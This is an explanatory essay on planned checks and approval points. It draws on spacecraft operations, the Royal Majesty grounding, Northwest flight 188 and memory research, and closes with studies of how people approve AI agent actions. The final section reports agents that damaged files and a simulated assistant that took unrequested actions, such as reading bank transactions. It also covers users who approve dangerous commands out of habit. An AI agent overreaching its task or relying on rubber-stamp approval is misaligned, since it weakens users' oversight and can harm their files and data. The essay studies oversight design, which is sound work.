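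Mars rovers need more frequent decisions. Operators usually plan one Martian day at a time, agree on the activities and then transmit them together. Ten people who worked on the Curiosity and Perseverance missions described how they reach that agreement within a fixed period (Chan, Argueta and colleagues, 2021, *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*). Scientists propose observations, engineers simulate them to find out which the rover can manage, and the two groups negotiate a plan before translating it into commands.

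Much of the information they exchange is about other people's intentions. Chan and colleagues sorted the interviewees' remarks into three types of coordinating work. About 40 per cent concerned translating between scientists and engineers, 31 per cent keeping the group focused on its deadline and priorities, and 28 per cent filling gaps in colleagues' knowledge, such as late news about the rover's condition. These percentages measure how much people talked about each activity, not how much it improved the plan. Still, the missions created some of the coordinating roles months after operations began, once the need was obvious. Even when a team knows exactly when it must send its commands, it may have none ready because its members want different things.

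More autonomous spacecraft would change what people are asked to approve. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) presents a case study by researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory of a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. A signal from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth, and a flyby of Triton is short, so a volcanic plume might be out of view before anyone on Earth could respond.

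In the proposed workflow, scientists and engineers send goals and priorities instead of a fixed list of commands. They can include more observations than the spacecraft has time for, as long as they rank them. A quick simulation gives an early idea of what the onboard software is likely to do, and more detailed simulations then cover a range of possible outcomes. The team examines the bad outcomes, changes the goals and reruns the simulations until its members are satisfied, then transmits the goals.

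Suppose the camera restarts during the flyby and one observation takes longer than planned. The software drops a low-priority target to save one that the mission will have no other chance to observe. The operators have approved the priorities that led to this schedule, but not the schedule itself. This approach goes further than the ATV's flight rules because the spacecraft chooses among many acceptable actions as well as applying the criteria. It has a similar weakness, since the team can review only the outcomes that its simulations produce.

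Operators also have to work out afterwards what happened. Autonomous software may handle a fault so smoothly that the data sent home look normal and a developing problem goes unnoticed. Castano and colleagues therefore propose tools that link each onboard decision to the goals, the spacecraft's condition and what it detected around it. Operators need this explanation before the next planning session because they will otherwise set new goals based on a mistaken idea of the spacecraft's state. JPL staff tried mock-ups of the tools, which Castano and colleagues judged suitable from preliminary results. That judgement does not establish whether missions planned this way would collect more or better data.

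### NASA's experiment with communication delay

In May and June 2012, NASA tested how delay affects a crew and its ground team. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes the test, which used a mock-up of a deep-space habitat at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Each crew had a commander and three flight engineers, and a flight control team at eight consoles supported them. All participants were experienced astronauts or flight controllers.

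Crews repeatedly worked through a two-hour schedule of 12 activities, which included moving water between tanks. Some runs went to plan, some included several equipment failures, and others included a medical emergency. The experimenters also varied the delay and the equipment:

| What varied | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Communication delay | 1.2 or 5 seconds (Moon), 50 seconds (near-Earth asteroid), 300 seconds (Mars) |
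| Events | None unexpected, equipment failures, medical emergency |
| Support | Present-day methods, or new tools and communication rules |

With present-day methods, the crew and the ground could communicate only by voice, so anyone who missed part of a message had to ask for it again. The comparison with one-way light times suggests that the 300-second delay applied in each direction. If so, the repeat took at least ten minutes to arrive, a twelfth of the session.

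The new tools reduced the need for the crew and ground controllers to ask each other for information. Text messages stayed on the screen, so people could reread them. An electronic procedure display marked each crew member's current step and shared it with controllers on the ground, who would otherwise have depended on spoken updates. Another tool diagnosed equipment faults and recommended a procedure, which let the crew begin a repair without waiting for experts on Earth.

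Workload generally rose with the delay for both the crew and the controllers. The new tools and communication rules lowered it for both groups and made their work easier to coordinate. The effect was clearest at the longest delay. As the delay grew from 50 to 300 seconds, the crew's workload ratings increased with present-day methods but stayed level or fell with the new ones. Frank and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary.

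This is better evidence of a benefit than a successful mission, because the experimenters compared two ways of working on similar tasks. However, participants always used present-day methods first, so they had more practice by the time they used the new tools. This practice alone could have lowered their workload. The experimenters also introduced the tools together, so the comparison cannot show which one helped most.

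The experiment provides less evidence about scheduled contact, because the crew did not have to wait for a contact window before sending a message, although each message arrived late. In the runs with present-day methods, the crew did have a planned 15-minute conference with the ground before starting work, in which controllers passed on details such as the target water level and how long filling the tank should take. In the other runs, a longer period of preparation replaced the separate conference. A test of scheduled contact itself would keep the delay and tools the same while some crews exchanged messages only at times they knew in advance and others at unpredictable times.

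### Stopping points in a reactor start-up

Automated start-up at nuclear power stations can include go/no-go points. In the advanced boiling water reactor, computers can carry out much of a normal start-up. They withdraw control rods until the chain reaction sustains itself, heat and pressurise the reactor, bring the turbine up to speed, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power. The designers divided this work with "breakpoints", where the automation waits until an operator confirms that it should begin the next stage.

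The default action is therefore to hold the sequence, but conditions in the plant still change during a hold. Some products of the chain reaction absorb neutrons, and as their quantity changes, the control system may have to adjust the rods to keep the power steady. Cooling must continue too, and automatic protection systems can still shut the reactor down without the operator's confirmation.

Breakpoints occur when the plant reaches a specified state rather than at a set time. As the temperature and pressure approach the values for the next breakpoint, the operator can check whether the equipment for the following stage is ready. At the breakpoint, she needs to know that the previous stage is complete, that no fault makes the next stage unsafe, and what the automation will do once she confirms.

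A breakpoint gives the operator a chance to catch a fault, but she could also press the button because the display shows that the stage is complete. To measure the benefit, researchers could have crews run the same start-up in a simulator with and without breakpoints, keeping the displays and alarms identical. In some runs, a valve would stick shortly before a stage that depended on it, without triggering an alarm. The researchers would record how often each group noticed the stuck valve before that stage began, and how often crews with breakpoints stopped a start-up when nothing was wrong.

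## Planned checks that failed on the Royal Majesty and Northwest flight 188

A planned check can fail because nobody makes it, or because the person who makes it learns nothing from it. In 2009 the pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew past their destination without starting their descent. In 1995 the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty plotted their position every hour, as ordered, and still ran aground about 17 nautical miles from where they thought they were. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both cases and reported in detail what went wrong. But people know about these cases because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often planned checks fail.

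### A loose cable

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to its GPS antenna came loose within about an hour. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without correcting for wind or current. Over the next 33 hours, a wind from the east-north-east pushed the ship off its route at an average of about half a knot.

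The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirping and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on its screen. The receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, so an officer at the console could not easily see or hear it. The installers had not connected its switch for an external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read that mark, so the autopilot steered by the estimates as if they came from satellites.

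The autopilot continuously estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from its estimate by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log, so they stayed almost identical however far the ship drifted.

### What the officers checked

The navigator made one good check at about 12:30, when he compared the GPS with Loran-C, a separate navigation system that used radio stations on land. The two agreed to within about a mile. The GPS first failed about 20 minutes later.

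| Planned check | What it drew on | Why it did not reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly position fix | GPS coordinates, copied onto a chart | The autopilot used the same coordinates |
| Master's visits to the bridge | The plotted fixes and a map on the radar screen | Both came from the GPS |
| First buoy, due at about 19:15 | A radar echo in the expected place | It was probably a different buoy |
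| Second buoy | The watch officer's word | He had not seen the buoy |
| Depth alarm, normally set to 3 metres | The echo sounder | The alarm was still at its harbour setting of 0 metres |

The master required the hourly fixes, and company rules required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not specify which source to use. Officers plotted a fix by reading the coordinates from the GPS receiver, which also displayed "DR". If they did this every hour, they would have had more than 30 chances to notice the letters. The officers all knew what the letters meant, and all testified that they had not seen them.

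The chief officer said he compared the GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the drift, which must have been around 14 miles by then. Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The board concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

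The first buoy marked the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. At 16:45 the master telephoned to ask when it would appear, and the chief officer said in about two and a half hours. At 18:45 an echo appeared on the radar, seven miles away and roughly where the chief officer expected the buoy. It probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck and was 15 miles from the one he was looking for. The ship passed the source of the echo at 19:20, but he could not see it in the glare of the setting sun. When the master called again, the chief officer said that they had passed the buoy and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he had never seen it, and the master did not ask whether he had.

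This mistake was easier to make because the chief officer knew when and where the buoy should appear, and he accepted the first echo that fitted. He had worked out the time from the GPS position, so the echo seemed to confirm that the GPS was right.

The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never found the next buoy but twice told the master that he had seen it. He later said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have failed to show the buoy. Company rules required him to call the master if a navigation mark did not appear on time. Lookouts also reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the Boston lanes can't normally see. At 22:25 the ship hit a shoal. Nobody was hurt, but the repairs and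 lost revenue came to about $7 million.

### Why agreement looked like confirmation

How much a check should reassure anyone depends on how likely it is to give the same result when something is wrong:

strength of evidence = P(check agrees, if the position is right) / P(check agrees, if the position is wrong).

Near the American coast, Loran-C and GPS normally agreed to within about 500 metres. They would almost certainly have disagreed with the ship 15 miles off its route, so the probability of agreement when the position is wrong, the denominator of the ratio, is close to zero. Agreement would therefore have been strong evidence that the position was right. A fix copied from the GPS agrees with a map drawn from the GPS whether the position is right or wrong. Both probabilities are 1, and their ratio is 1, so even thirty such fixes provide no evidence that the position is right.

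The second officer's answers about the buoy were equally uninformative, since he said yes without having seen it. The radar echo was better evidence. If a ship on the wrong course would find some echo in the expected place one time in ten, an echo would be up to 10 times as likely on the right course as on the wrong one. That supports the position but isn't strong enough evidence to stop looking.

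The officers had reason to trust the system, which had been reliable for about three years. When the GPS had lost its signal before, the map on the radar had jumped about and the position alarm had usually sounded. The officers seem to have concluded that if the alarm was silent, the GPS was working. The letters on the receiver were meant to be the main indication of its status, with the alarm as a backup, but the crew relied on the alarm alone. The NTSB calls this "primary/backup inversion", a term from Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper on flight-deck automation.

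The master said he did not verify the position himself because his officers had reported both buoys and the map showed the ship on its route. These reasons were not independent, because the officers had used the same map and GPS positions to decide what to tell him.

### A descent that nobody started

Flight 188 left San Diego for Minneapolis on 21 October 2009 with 144 passengers. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2010) traces the trouble to 18:57, when a controller told the crew to change radio frequency. The first officer read the new frequency back correctly, but he probably started to dial it in and never pressed the button to activate it. Dinner was being served at about that time, and the captain was probably out of the cockpit for a toilet break, with a flight attendant standing in for him under security rules, so no second pilot was there to notice the mistake.

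When the captain came back, the pilots began discussing a confusing new system for choosing their work schedules. Both got out laptops, which airline policy prohibited. The captain later estimated that the conversation lasted about 15 minutes. The crew made no radio transmissions for an hour and a quarter.

The report does not give a time for the planned descent. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every thousand feet, so an aircraft at 37,000 feet should start down about 111 nautical miles from the airport, which is about 15 minutes away at 450 knots. Flight 188 reached the last waypoint in its programmed route at about 20:01. If that waypoint was near the airport, the descent was due at roughly 19:45.

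A controller would normally have given the crew permission to descend, and that call would have reminded them to do so. Because they were on the wrong frequency, they had only their displays to remind them. NTSB investigators flew the route again in a simulator to find out what the displays would have shown.

| Point in the flight | Message to the pilots |
|---|---|
| 180 miles from Minneapolis | Amber request for landing data on both pilots' control units |
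| After the planned start of the descent | "DECELERATE" on both main flight displays |
| 30 seconds before the last waypoint | Amber warning that the programmed route was about to end |
| At the last waypoint | Steering mode changed from "NAV" to "HDG", and dashes replaced the route |

The airline's dispatchers also sent eight text messages. Each would have made a green light flash for 30 seconds and then stay on, but none of these alerts made a sound. The first officer's laptop was on the tray table in front of him. Depending on its position, a laptop could hide the main displays, though probably not the screen with the green light. Controllers also tried the emergency frequency, and the NTSB could not establish why the pilots did not answer.

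After the last waypoint, the aircraft held its heading and altitude and continued past Minneapolis for about 12 minutes. Then a flight attendant called the cockpit to ask when they would land, because passengers had connections to catch. The captain saw no flight plan on his control unit, and his map showed Duluth to the left and Eau Claire to the right. At 20:12:46 the first officer radioed that they had overflown their destination. The report puts the attendant's call at about 20:15, but it must have come before the radio call. The pilots turned back and landed safely.

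Less is known about the pilots' thinking than about the aircraft's movements. The voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes, which began during the final approach, so the account of the conversation comes from interviews. The pilots may have forgotten the descent altogether, or they may have remembered it but believed it was still some way off.

### Hollow checks and missed actions

The hourly position fixes on the Royal Majesty were hollow checks, because the officers made them on time but used no information independent of the system they were checking. The descent of flight 188 was a missed action, meaning a planned step that nobody remembered when it was due. If the forgotten step is a check, the failure is called a missed check.

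Both kinds of failure occurred in both cases. The crew of the Royal Majesty should have changed the depth alarm from its harbour setting after leaving Bermuda, but probably forgot. Set to its usual 3 metres, the alarm might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding. During flight 188, a supervisor in Denver saw that his centre had transferred the aircraft electronically to Minneapolis and assumed that the crew were back in radio contact. The transfer showed only which controllers were responsible for the aircraft, so it could not confirm radio contact.

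Other people can notice a missed action more easily than a check that was done but verified nothing, because the check leaves a complete and reassuring record. Controllers could tell that the pilots of flight 188 were not answering, although they were slow to act on it, and the flight attendant wondered why the plane had not landed. By contrast, anyone who inspected the Royal Majesty's chart that evening would have found a neat line of hourly fixes along the planned route.

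### Remembering without a reminder

Prospective memory is remembering to do what one had planned. Stone, Dismukes and Remington (2001) point out that there is a delay between forming the intention and being able to carry it out, and that nobody prompts the person to remember, as somebody does in most memory tests by asking a question. Dismukes (2010), in *Remembrance of Things Future*, adds that when the time comes to act, people are busy with something else and are not trying to remember anything, so the intention has to come to mind by itself.

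Some intentions have a time-based cue, such as "start down at 19:45", and people have to keep track of the time to act on them. Others have an event-based cue, such as "start down when the controller clears us". An event can remind someone of the intention without clock-watching, but only if they notice it. The displays on flight 188 showed several possible event-based cues for the descent, but the pilots were looking at their laptops.

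Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019), in *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, measured how often people forget a delayed task when its cue is an event. They trained 78 students to manage simulated air traffic and analysed the results of 70. The students accepted aircraft entering their sector, changed the altitude of any that might come too close to another, and handed over departing aircraft by pressing the H key. Once in each five-minute run, a message told them to hand over a particular aircraft with an arrow key instead. That aircraft flashed blue at the boundary like every other departing aircraft, so the students had a cue to hand it over but no reminder to use the arrow key.

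Each student completed 32 runs. The delay between the message and the flash was 37, 77 or 117 seconds, and in half the runs a different sector replaced the main one for 27 seconds of that delay. Pressing H out of habit counted as forgetting.

Students forgot more often after longer delays. In the uninterrupted runs, the statistical model gave a coefficient of 0.64 for the trend across the three delays. If Wilson and colleagues used their software's standard coding for ordered conditions, the odds of forgetting after 117 seconds were

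*e*^(0.64 × √2) ≈ 2.5

times the odds after 37 seconds. Interruptions made no measurable difference, although 70 per cent of the students thought that the delayed task was the one they made hardest.

Holding the intention in mind also seemed to interfere with other work. Students caught 82 per cent of conflicts that overlapped with the delay and 88 per cent of the rest. Part of this difference may have come from the interruptions, when students could not see the main sector.

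These results do not apply directly to a cockpit. In PsyPost's *study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory of air traffic controllers*, Wilson said of similar earlier experiments that expert controllers would forget far less often than students. It is also unclear whether forgetting keeps rising over longer periods. Stone and colleagues found no difference between delays of one minute and five. Wilson and colleagues suggest this was because people in that experiment had several delayed tasks at once, and each new instruction reminded them of the others.

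Interruptions may have done no harm because the students always returned to a screen showing the relevant aircraft. The first officer of flight 188 went from the interrupted frequency change to dinner and then to a conversation, and nothing prompted him to check the radio again.

An operator who learns of a scheduled intervention point an hour ahead has more time to prepare but also more time to forget, so she needs another prompt when the point arrives.

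### An alarm when the action is due

A loud alarm at the planned start of the descent would have addressed the failure on flight 188. The pilots missed roughly half an hour of silent messages but responded at once to a call from the cabin. After the incident, Delta, which had merged with Northwest, planned to let dispatchers add a sound to some text messages. A countdown like those shown to drivers in some experiments would have been another silent display that the pilots could overlook.

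According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Research Offers Clues to Preventing Human Error*, the psychologist Shayne Loft and his colleagues found that people doing simulated air traffic control made far fewer errors with an automatic flashing reminder than with a static one like a sticky note. Loft warns that reminders can become distracting if they come too often or at the wrong time.

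An alarm helps much less when the operator makes the check but doesn't verify anything. If an alarm had sounded at 19:15 to signal that the first buoy was due, the Royal Majesty's chief officer would have looked at the radar, where he was already watching the wrong echo.

Alarms can also give people more to remember. The Royal Majesty's depth alarm would have sounded continuously in harbour, so the crew set it to zero and then had to remember to change it back. People may stop making their own checks once they trust an alarm, as the ship's officers did. The NTSB compares them with the crew in the Detroit crash, who apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps.

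### A second source of information

Comparing the GPS every hour with Loran-C, an independent source, would have revealed the drift long before the ship reached the shoals. Loran-C was already on the bridge, but the second officer did not use it because he regarded it as a backup for when the GPS failed. The procedure therefore has to require the comparison, or the equipment has to make it automatically, as the NTSB recommended.

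The sources must also be independent in what they measure. The autopilot and the GPS receiver came from different manufacturers, but after the cable failed, both used the same compass and speed log.

Comparing two sources can produce false alarms. Near Bermuda the two systems normally differed by half a mile to a mile, so an alarm set at 200 metres would have sounded for much of the voyage. An alarm set at two miles would have taken about four hours to sound at half a knot of drift. That would have been early enough on a 34-hour voyage, but perhaps not for a ship already close to shoals.

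A disagreement between the GPS and Loran-C doesn't show which one is wrong. The officers considered the GPS superior, so they might have blamed Loran-C. They would then have needed a third source, such as the depth of the water, and time to consult it.

More data would probably not have helped flight 188. Its displays were correct, and the pilots were not reading them.

### Asking how the officer knows

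When the master asked whether his officers had seen the buoys, he was in effect deciding whether to approve the ship's progress, and he accepted a yes. If he had required a reason, the chief officer would have had to say that he had identified the first buoy by radar alone, and the master could then have asked him to confirm it another way. Requiring a reason can reveal an inadequate check because the person has to explain how they got the answer.

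This is an inference from one conversation, and no experiment here tests it. The second officer had already lied about the next buoy and could have invented a reason too. He might also have said truthfully that the GPS showed the ship on track, which might have satisfied the master, who trusted the same map. Asking for a particular observation, such as the buoy's pattern of flashes, would be better. The first buoy flashed four times every 20 seconds and the one marking the wreck flashed every 2.5 seconds, so an officer who could see the light could tell them apart.

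Reasons take time to give and to assess. An officer who has to give one every hour will probably start repeating the same phrase, and the master will stop listening. The requirement also cannot help with a missed action, because an officer who has forgotten a step will not ask anyone to approve it.

### A safe default action

A default action limits the harm when people miss a step. For flight 188, the default was to continue on the same heading at 37,000 feet. This kept the aircraft flying safely for a while, but took it away from its destination and used up fuel. An automatic descent might have been worse, because no controller had cleared the airspace below.

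Spacecraft can sometimes hold their position while controllers decide what to do. An airliner cannot stop, but it could circle at its last waypoint by default. It would then stay near the airport, and air traffic controllers would know where to find it. However, it would still burn fuel and occupy busy airspace, and distracted pilots might not notice a gentle turn. Circling would give the pilots some time, but they would still need an alarm to alert them.

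Much of the trouble on the Royal Majesty came from the GPS receiver's default, which was to continue supplying plausible positions after it lost the satellites. According to the NTSB, the autopilot's makers had expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank positions or none at all. The autopilot would then have switched to its own position estimate and highlighted the change on its displays and the radar screens. The ship would probably have been safer if the receiver had stopped working when it lost the satellites.

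That design would have interrupted the crew more often. Before the company moved the antenna in February 1995, the GPS regularly lost its signal for a few minutes at a time. If a warning had come with each loss, the officers might have learned to ignore it.

Even a well-chosen default needs a trigger. Under company rules, the default was already to call the master if a buoy did not appear on time. This did not help with the first buoy, because the chief officer believed he had found it.

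## Approval points in the work of AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task with tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a command line. If an office manager asks one to book a conference trip, it could compare flights, choose a hotel, fill in the forms and pay without her help. Its designers might instead have it show her a plan and wait until she accepts it. They might also have it stop after certain steps so that she can review the work, or ask permission just before an action with serious consequences, such as paying.

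### Which approvals the user can foresee

Plan approval is a scheduled intervention point because the user knows that the plan will appear soon after she describes the task. A review after a set step is also scheduled if she has seen the list of steps, although she may not know what time the agent will reach it.

A permission prompt is harder to classify as scheduled or unscheduled. The designer wrote the rule that triggers it, such as "ask before any payment", but the user can expect it only if the plan mentions a payment. If the agent decides halfway through a task to delete duplicate files and must ask first, the prompt is unscheduled for the user.

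If the user doesn't respond to an approval prompt, the agent usually waits by default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this default and recommends stating it in the prompt. It also recommends that the prompt include a plain-language summary of the action, the agent's reasons, an indication of how easily the user could undo the action, and options to approve, modify or reject it.

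### Taking part in the plan, the execution or both

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the value of plan approval and step review separately. The study recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly produced very poor plans. Each person did six everyday tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, in a simulation that used no real money.

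In one of four conditions, 63 participants left both the plan and its execution to the agent. Another 64 reviewed only the execution, 61 worked only on the plan, and 60 did both. Those who worked on the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps. Those who reviewed the execution saw each action before it happened and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action.

The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's first plan was faulty and three for which it was sound. They rated the plans from 1 to 5 and checked whether the agent achieved the correct outcome.

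| Task | Rating of the agent's plan | Rating after user involvement (plan only / both) | Correct, no user involvement | Correct, execution only | Correct, plan only | Correct, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currencies | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
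| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 / 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences in average success rate were not statistically significant, but some tasks showed clear effects. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. In the Japan trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. People who reviewed the execution corrected this more often, although more than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong outcome.

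A sound plan did not guarantee a good result on the other tasks either. Of 717 attempts with a top-rated plan, 235 went wrong. In nearly half of these, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, and in nearly half it failed to produce a valid action. A reviewer could not have caught either kind of error by reading the plan.

### When edits made a sound plan worse

User involvement lowered the quality of all three sound plans, most of all in the alarm task. Among people who did not review the execution, the success rate fell from 95 per cent with the agent's own plan to 75 per cent with the edited plan.

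Deletions may explain some of the damage. Participants deleted steps 394 times, compared with 183 additions and 126 splits, and deleting a step also removed the details beneath it. Some participants complained that the plans were too detailed, but the agent needed those details to fill in its actions. Others asked for an undo button, so some deletions may have been accidents.

The overall value of editing depends on how often the agent's plan is faulty. Averaged over the three tasks with faulty plans, working on the plan raised the success rate by about 2.7 percentage points. Over the three with sound plans, it lowered the rate by about 6.3. If *q* is the share of plans that are faulty, editing therefore breaks even when

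2.7*q* = 6.3(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.7.

On these figures, editing would help only if more than 70 per cent of plans were faulty. That estimate is very rough, because planning significantly affected the outcome, in the statistical sense, only in the currency and alarm tasks. It also does not cover users who can only accept or reject a plan. They cannot damage a plan by deleting a line, but they may waste time by rejecting a good one.

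He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. They counted trust as "calibrated" if a person trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other. When people could not edit the three faulty plans, only 3 to 21 per cent had calibrated trust, so at least 79 per cent trusted each one. Letting them edit the plans did not significantly improve calibration.

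Those figures overstate how gullible people were. The credit card plan counted as faulty, but trusting it was reasonable because it led to the correct outcome 78 per cent of the time when nobody intervened. The currency plan is a better test because it never worked unedited, yet 80 to 89 per cent of people trusted it. It was clearly laid out and mentioned both transactions, and only someone who remembered the one-action rule would have seen the problem.

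User involvement also had drawbacks. Working on the plan increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and reviewing the execution took more effort. People were less confident in the stage they had worked on. Step review can probably do more than the experiment showed, because users could not change the plan once execution began, so anyone who noticed the missing currency transaction at that point could not add it.

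### Joint planning and action approvals in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system from Microsoft that lets the plan change during the work. After the user describes a task, the system shows her an editable list of steps and does nothing until she accepts it. If the work later stalls, the system can draw up a new plan and wait for her approval again, a pause she cannot foresee. In a test on difficult web puzzles, run without a user, the system made a new plan on about 53 per cent of tasks.

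Magentic-UI also has an "action guard". Its designers labelled each type of action by whether the user could reverse it. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so a separate language model determines whether each click needs approval. This keeps the number of prompts down but makes them harder to predict, since the same kind of click may need approval on one page and not on another.

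To estimate how much human help improves results, the researchers had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI agents. The system answered 30.3 per cent correctly on its own and 51.9 per cent with a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each question. It asked this user for help on only a tenth of the questions, and about once on each of those.

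That makes human help appear to take very little effort, but the simulated user also commented on plans, and it supplied the final answer on 18 per cent of questions because the system had not given one. The gain therefore cannot be credited to any single intervention point. A simulated user is also always attentive and available, unlike a human operator.

Twelve people tried the system in hour-long sessions, supervising three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They often edited the plans to add preferences the agent could not have known. Half thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to the shopping cart, but several wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to approve a plan change they had just requested.

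Two participants had trouble picking up a task they had left alone, and one of them said it was hard to go back after missing the moment when the system needed input. Four found it easy, one of them because the system always provided a summary. One participant noticed that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the answer anyway.

### Approval by habit

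Most people who use coding agents face many more prompts than this. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions, including some with its coding agent, Claude Code. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

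These users seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. The higher interruption rate doesn't prove that they were watching more closely, because a user who approves every action can refuse one and has less need to interrupt. According to the study, part of the change may also be people setting up the product as they prefer, since Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default.

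Growing trust could explain this trend, but so could fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to keep work moving. Software practitioners interviewed for the paper described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because nearly all the commands may have been safe. To measure what people miss, the company commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each used the agent for coding work, and one ordinary prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per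 cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been fast and careless from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the decline. But even the 17 per cent recorded before anyone had much time to get tired is poor.

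Uninformative prompts are another likely reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned off approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

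### The case for fewer, better-prepared approvals

Users may think more carefully about plans than about commands. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, although some rejections must have reflected a change of mind or a preference rather than a fault in the plan.

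Designers can remove many approval prompts without removing the protection, for example by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can act freely because it cannot affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. A sandbox works only if someone has set its boundary correctly, but it leaves the user with fewer decisions and more time for each.

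*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how to space out approvals. The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the final result was wrong, participants usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, corrected it and waited while the agent redid everything after it. The researchers then built a model of this sequence that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time, given how often the agent makes mistakes and how long each stage takes.

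Forty-eight people then tested the checkpoints by supervising simulated agents through shopping, image editing and a cooking game, with 8 to 16 steps per task. Each person tried both the chosen checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

| Position of the agent's error | Change in total time with checkpoints |
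|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

An early error spoils more of the work that follows, so catching it soon saves the most work. People also spent 38 per cent less time on each check, because they had only the latest steps to consider. These results support holding a few reviews rather than one at the end, but they do not show that a few are better than many, because no participant in the main experiment reviewed every step.

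### The case for reviewing every step

Reviewing each action lets the user catch errors that are not in the plan, including most of the failures that He and colleagues found after a sound plan. It also lets the user catch an agent doing more than it should. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks the participants had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

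One group approved every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten to the user. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Every action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
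| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group that set rules saw fewer prompts but was no more careful. It blocked significantly less than the group asked to approve every action, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the actions when asked. They had thought about the categories in advance but had not decided any particular case. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, although Yan did not test this.

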